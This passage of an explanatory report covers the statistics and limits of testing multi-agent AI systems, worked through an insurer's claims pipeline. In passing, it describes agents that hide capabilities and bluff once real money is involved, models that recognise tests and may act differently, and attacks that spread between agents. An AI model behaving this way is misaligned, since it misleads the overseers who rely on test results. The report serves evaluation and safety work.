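If all 300 runs pass, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.0099, or about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of runs. The bound rises to about 1.6% if one of the 300 runs fails, and to about 2.6% if three do.

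The bound means that a system that fails more than 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. It is not an estimate of how often the system fails. Even a low failure rate can mean many failures in use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fails on 0.5% of its actions. Over 1,000 unattended actions, it would fail five times on average and have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. The insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, so its system could pass all 300 runs and still get about ten claims wrong every day.

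The tester normally must choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the bound too low. A fixed plan can waste money on a system that is clearly going to fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) suggests adding runs only while the early results leave a realistic chance of passing. This approach needs a bound that allows for repeated checks, such as the one in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which requires somewhat more runs.

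The formula applies to independent runs, and messages within a run are not independent. Suppose each of the 300 runs contains 40 messages, or 12,000 in total. A tester who treated every message as separate evidence would conclude that at most 0.025% of messages are wrong. But if a false note at the start of a run makes all 40 of its messages wrong, each run provides only one piece of evidence. The true share of wrong messages could then be 1%, which is 40 times higher. A single run of 12,000 correct messages would be even weaker evidence, because the upper bound after one clean run is 95%.

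The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks. *evalci* (2026), which builds on Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), reports that the standard error can more than triple once the tester accounts for repeated answers to the same question. A tester who ignores a threefold difference overstates the amount of evidence by a factor of about nine.

Runs can also depend on each other. If the insurer runs 30 claims ten times each, it learns a lot about those 30 claims but much less about the next 300 customers. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers count attempts in different ways. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither count can be used directly in the formula.

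### What combinations do to the cost

A system of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents can form 45 pairs and fifty can form 1,225. These numbers double if it matters which agent speaks first. Groups of three add 120 combinations for ten agents and 19,600 for fifty. Earlier exchanges also affect behaviour, so the same pair may need testing with several histories.

Suppose the insurer wants to show that each pair fails at most 1% of the time. Testing each pair separately at 95% confidence does not give 95% confidence in all of them together, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) explains for a similar set of checks. If all 45 pairs failed slightly more than 1% of the time, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one passed by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the pairs,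 which means each pair needs more runs.

| Agents | Pairs | Clean runs for 95% confidence in each pair separately | Clean runs for 95% confidence in all pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 897 | 1,224 |
| 10 | 45 | 13,455 | 30,465 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 366,275 | 1,232,350 |

If a run costs £2, testing every pair costs about £61,000 for ten agents and about £2.5 million for fifty. The insurer might have to pay this again after a model upgrade.

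An insurer that only needs to know its system's overall failure rate can avoid most of this testing by running the complete system on a random sample of real claims. If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. This holds whether the system has three agents or fifty, because the sample contains each interaction about as often as it occurs in use. But the sample provides little information about rare interactions. If two agents interact on only one claim in 500, there is a 55% chance that the test never includes that interaction.

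Some rules ask for probabilistic thresholds, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. A provider can demonstrate a 1% average failure rate with fairly few tests, but demonstrating that rate for every combination of agents may take too many tests to be practical. A threshold should therefore specify which cases, which agents and how long a run it covers. Otherwise, a provider could meet it by testing the system mainly on easy cases.

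### Why results may not carry over to real use

The validity gap is the difference between what happens in a test and what happens in use. Reid and colleagues consider it wide for multi-agent systems because current methods rely on simplified simulations. More runs do not narrow it, because they cannot reveal a problem that the simulation leaves out.

One cause is that the system's boundary may move, because agents and the links between them can change during deployment. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes systems that generate their own structure while they run, so nobody can examine that structure beforehand. The best remedy is to block any link that was not in the test. The insurer's gateway could let the assessment agent contact only the agents and tools on the approved list. This makes the system less flexible, but it keeps the test result relevant.

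An unrealistic sandbox is easier to correct if the tester knows how it differs from real use. Suppose the agents make errors on 10% of unreadable invoices and 0.5% of readable ones. If 2% of the invoices in the sandbox are unreadable, the overall error rate is 0.69%. If 12% of real invoices are unreadable, the insurer should expect an error rate of 1.64%:

0.12 × 10% + 0.88 × 0.5% = 1.64%

This adjustment works only for differences that the insurer has measured. A small pilot can reveal others. If the pilot's error rate is far from 1.64%, there is probably a difference that the insurer has not measured.

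Unknown counterparties are harder to test, because they may have a reason to hide what they can do. Reid and colleagues point out that one example proves an agent has a capability, but ruling the capability out would take an exhaustive test of an agent that may be trying to avoid detection. A repairer's agent could bargain honestly in a joint test and then bluff when real money is at stake. The insurer should therefore find out how much a hostile agent could gain. Even if none of 20 attack strategies raises the price of a repair by more than £300, an untested one might raise it further. The insurer can rely on a limit enforced by ordinary software, such as refusing any price more than £400 above an independent estimate, whatever the counterparty tries.

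Some effects build up too slowly for a short test. Suppose false notes about repairers begin to cause wrong payments only after the agents have handled 500 claims. A test that clears their memories every 50 claims will never detect this. Longer runs would, but 300 runs of 1,000 claims each require 300,000 claims. The insurer can avoid that much testing by keeping the agents within the range it has tested. If the test runs lasted 200 claims, it can clear the agents' memories after every 200 claims in live use. This would not remove errors in the shared claim file, so some test runs should start with a copy of the live file.

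Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models performed well above chance at telling records of tests from records of real use, but it did not examine whether this recognition changed their behaviour. An insurer can reduce the problem by building tests from real claims, and can look for signs of it by comparing the agents' behaviour in the sandbox with their behaviour on similar live claims.

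### When the agents change their environment

A test can become outdated because of the agents that passed it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a few other agents. Six months later, it may compete for the same places with dozens of agents, which may have adapted their strategies. The idea comes from Perdomo and colleagues' work on "performative prediction", in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome.

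Suppose the insurer's agent offers repairers the average price they asked for in the latest test. The repairers' agents respond by asking for £200 plus half the offer. When the insurer offers £300, they ask for £350. The insurer retests and offers £350, and they ask for £375. The offer and the asking price eventually meet at £400. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, because the prediction is correct for the conditions it creates. They also worked out when repeated retraining leads to such a point.

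Retraining does not always lead to a stable offer. If the repairers' agents asked for £200 plus 1.2 times the insurer's offer, an offer of £300 would bring a request for £560, and offering £560 would bring a request for £872. Each new test would be less accurate than the last, so regular retesting alone would not solve the problem. The insurer would have to stop basing its offers on the repairers' latest requests.

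Reid and colleagues recommend updating tests regularly and comparing the agents with an internal baseline. For example, the insurer could run the same 300 recorded claims every month. If those results stay the same while live results get worse, the environment has probably changed. If both get worse, the problem is more likely to be in the agents.

### Whether safe parts make a safe system

Testing whole systems is expensive, so it would be useful to prove that a system is safe from facts about its parts. Engineers can do this with some ordinary software. Each component comes with a guarantee that if its input meets certain conditions, its output will meet others. For example, one program might approve insurance claims only for amounts within the policy limit, and another might pay exactly the approved amount, once per claim. If the second program accepts instructions only from the first,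 the total paid on a claim cannot exceed the limit.

This reasoning is valid only if each guarantee holds for every permitted input, including untested ones. Each output must also meet the receiving component's conditions and mean the same thing in both components. Components must affect each other only through these outputs, and the components themselves must not change.

Guarantees about failure rates can also combine. If the intake agent gets at most 1% of claims wrong, the assessment agent 1% and the payment agent 0.5%, the chain gets at most 2.5% wrong, however their errors overlap. But this limit applies only if the assessment agent's rate holds for the messages it will get from intake. The upgraded intake agent broke that condition by using a new date format.

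Agents built on language models rarely meet these assumptions. They accept almost any text, so testers cannot check every input, and they may respond differently to the same input. They may also affect each other through shared memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) explains that routing rules and memory sharing help determine how quickly an attack spreads from one compromised agent and how hard it is to contain.

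*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing only the connections between agents. Four agents, acting as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, assessed 5,760 invented credit applications. In the sequential version, each agent saw the decisions of those before it, and the last agent's decision was final. The study ran all 24 possible orders with two Llama models and eight orders with a Qwen model.

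With the smaller Llama model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4%, depending on the order. With the larger one, it ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%, so the order changed the decision on at least 1,200 applications. The larger models' agents agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors. In a parallel version, the four agents decided separately and a fifth made the final decision. This removed the effect of order, but the smaller model then approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores.

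Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the pattern of connections between agents determines safety, and that neither aligning the individual models nor making them larger will make the system safe. Their experiment is good evidence that safe agents do not always form a safe system, but it does not support the whole conclusion.

The range of approval rates fell from 59 percentage points with the smaller Llama model to about 22 with the larger one, so the choice of model mattered. The main text gives 14 points for the larger models, while the appendix gives about 22. The larger Llama model worked fairly well in the parallel version, where it approved 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high ones. The experiment did not compare better-aligned agents with worse-aligned ones, so it cannot show that alignment matters less than the connections between agents. *An Outlook on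 the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) found that both affect whether errors grow or fade as they pass through a system.

A change in the approval rate is not necessarily a safety failure, because the agents had different priorities. Bajaj and colleagues want firms to show that their systems remain stable when the order of the agents changes. That is sensible for a swarm, in which the order varies from case to case, but less useful for an insurer whose claims always go from intake to assessment to payment. A firm that always uses the same order can test that order. Testing every order also quickly becomes impractical, because ten agents have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

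The insurer can still prove some narrow properties, such as a limit that ordinary software applies to every payment. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows how such a proof can reduce the testing that remains. The insurer would normally need about 30,000 clean runs to show that at most one claim in 10,000 ends in a certain kind of wrong payment. If it can prove that the failure is impossible on 98% of claims, it only has to show that the rate on the other 2% is at most 0.5%, which takes about 600 clean runs. It must know that the share is 2% and draw the test claims at random from that group.

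### Whether a weak test is worse than none

Some critics of weak tests worry that a pass gives people false confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often tests of single models could miss harmful behavior. A model that produces harmful output on one request in 1,000 has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Even the largest set in the study, with 2,100 requests, would miss the problem about 12% of the time.

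Test results become less reliable if a firm keeps testing new versions until one passes. Suppose every version fails on 1% of runs, and the firm gives each one a fresh test of 300 runs. Each version has only a 5% chance of completing its test without a failure, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten versions will do so. If the firm reports only that version's result, the implied bound on the failure rate is misleading. The firm can avoid this by reporting every attempt, or by giving the final version one last test that the developers have not seen.

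Reid and colleagues raise the related concern that a firm may use a benchmark that misses critical failures to justify deployment. An evaluator can refuse to supply that justification. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

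The case for partial tests is that they find real problems, which firms can then fix. Even a clean result rules out high failure rates under the conditions tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises firms that deploy multi-agent systems to test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has already passed its own evaluation. Firms are already deploying agents, so it would make little sense to withhold that advice until a complete test exists.

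The disagreement depends largely on what a firm does after a pass. Suppose 20 of every 100 systems have a serious flaw, and a partial test catches 12 of them without rejecting any good system. Of the 88 systems that pass, eight are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to about 9%. If the insurer would have used the system on the same claims without the test, the test has cut the risk by more than half. But if the insurer responds to the pass by going from 50 claims a day to 1,000, the expected harm is about nine times that of using an untested system on 50 claims a day, even though the risk per claim has fallen.

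The insurer can avoid this by matching the size of the release to the strength of the evidence. After 300 clean runs, it might process 50 claims a day with a limit of £2,000 each. If the failure rate were at the 1% bound and every failure cost the full £2,000, the expected loss would be £1,000 a day. With 1,000 claims a day and a £5,000 limit, the expected loss on the same assumptions would be £50,000 a day, so the insurer should have a much lower bound before it expands that far.
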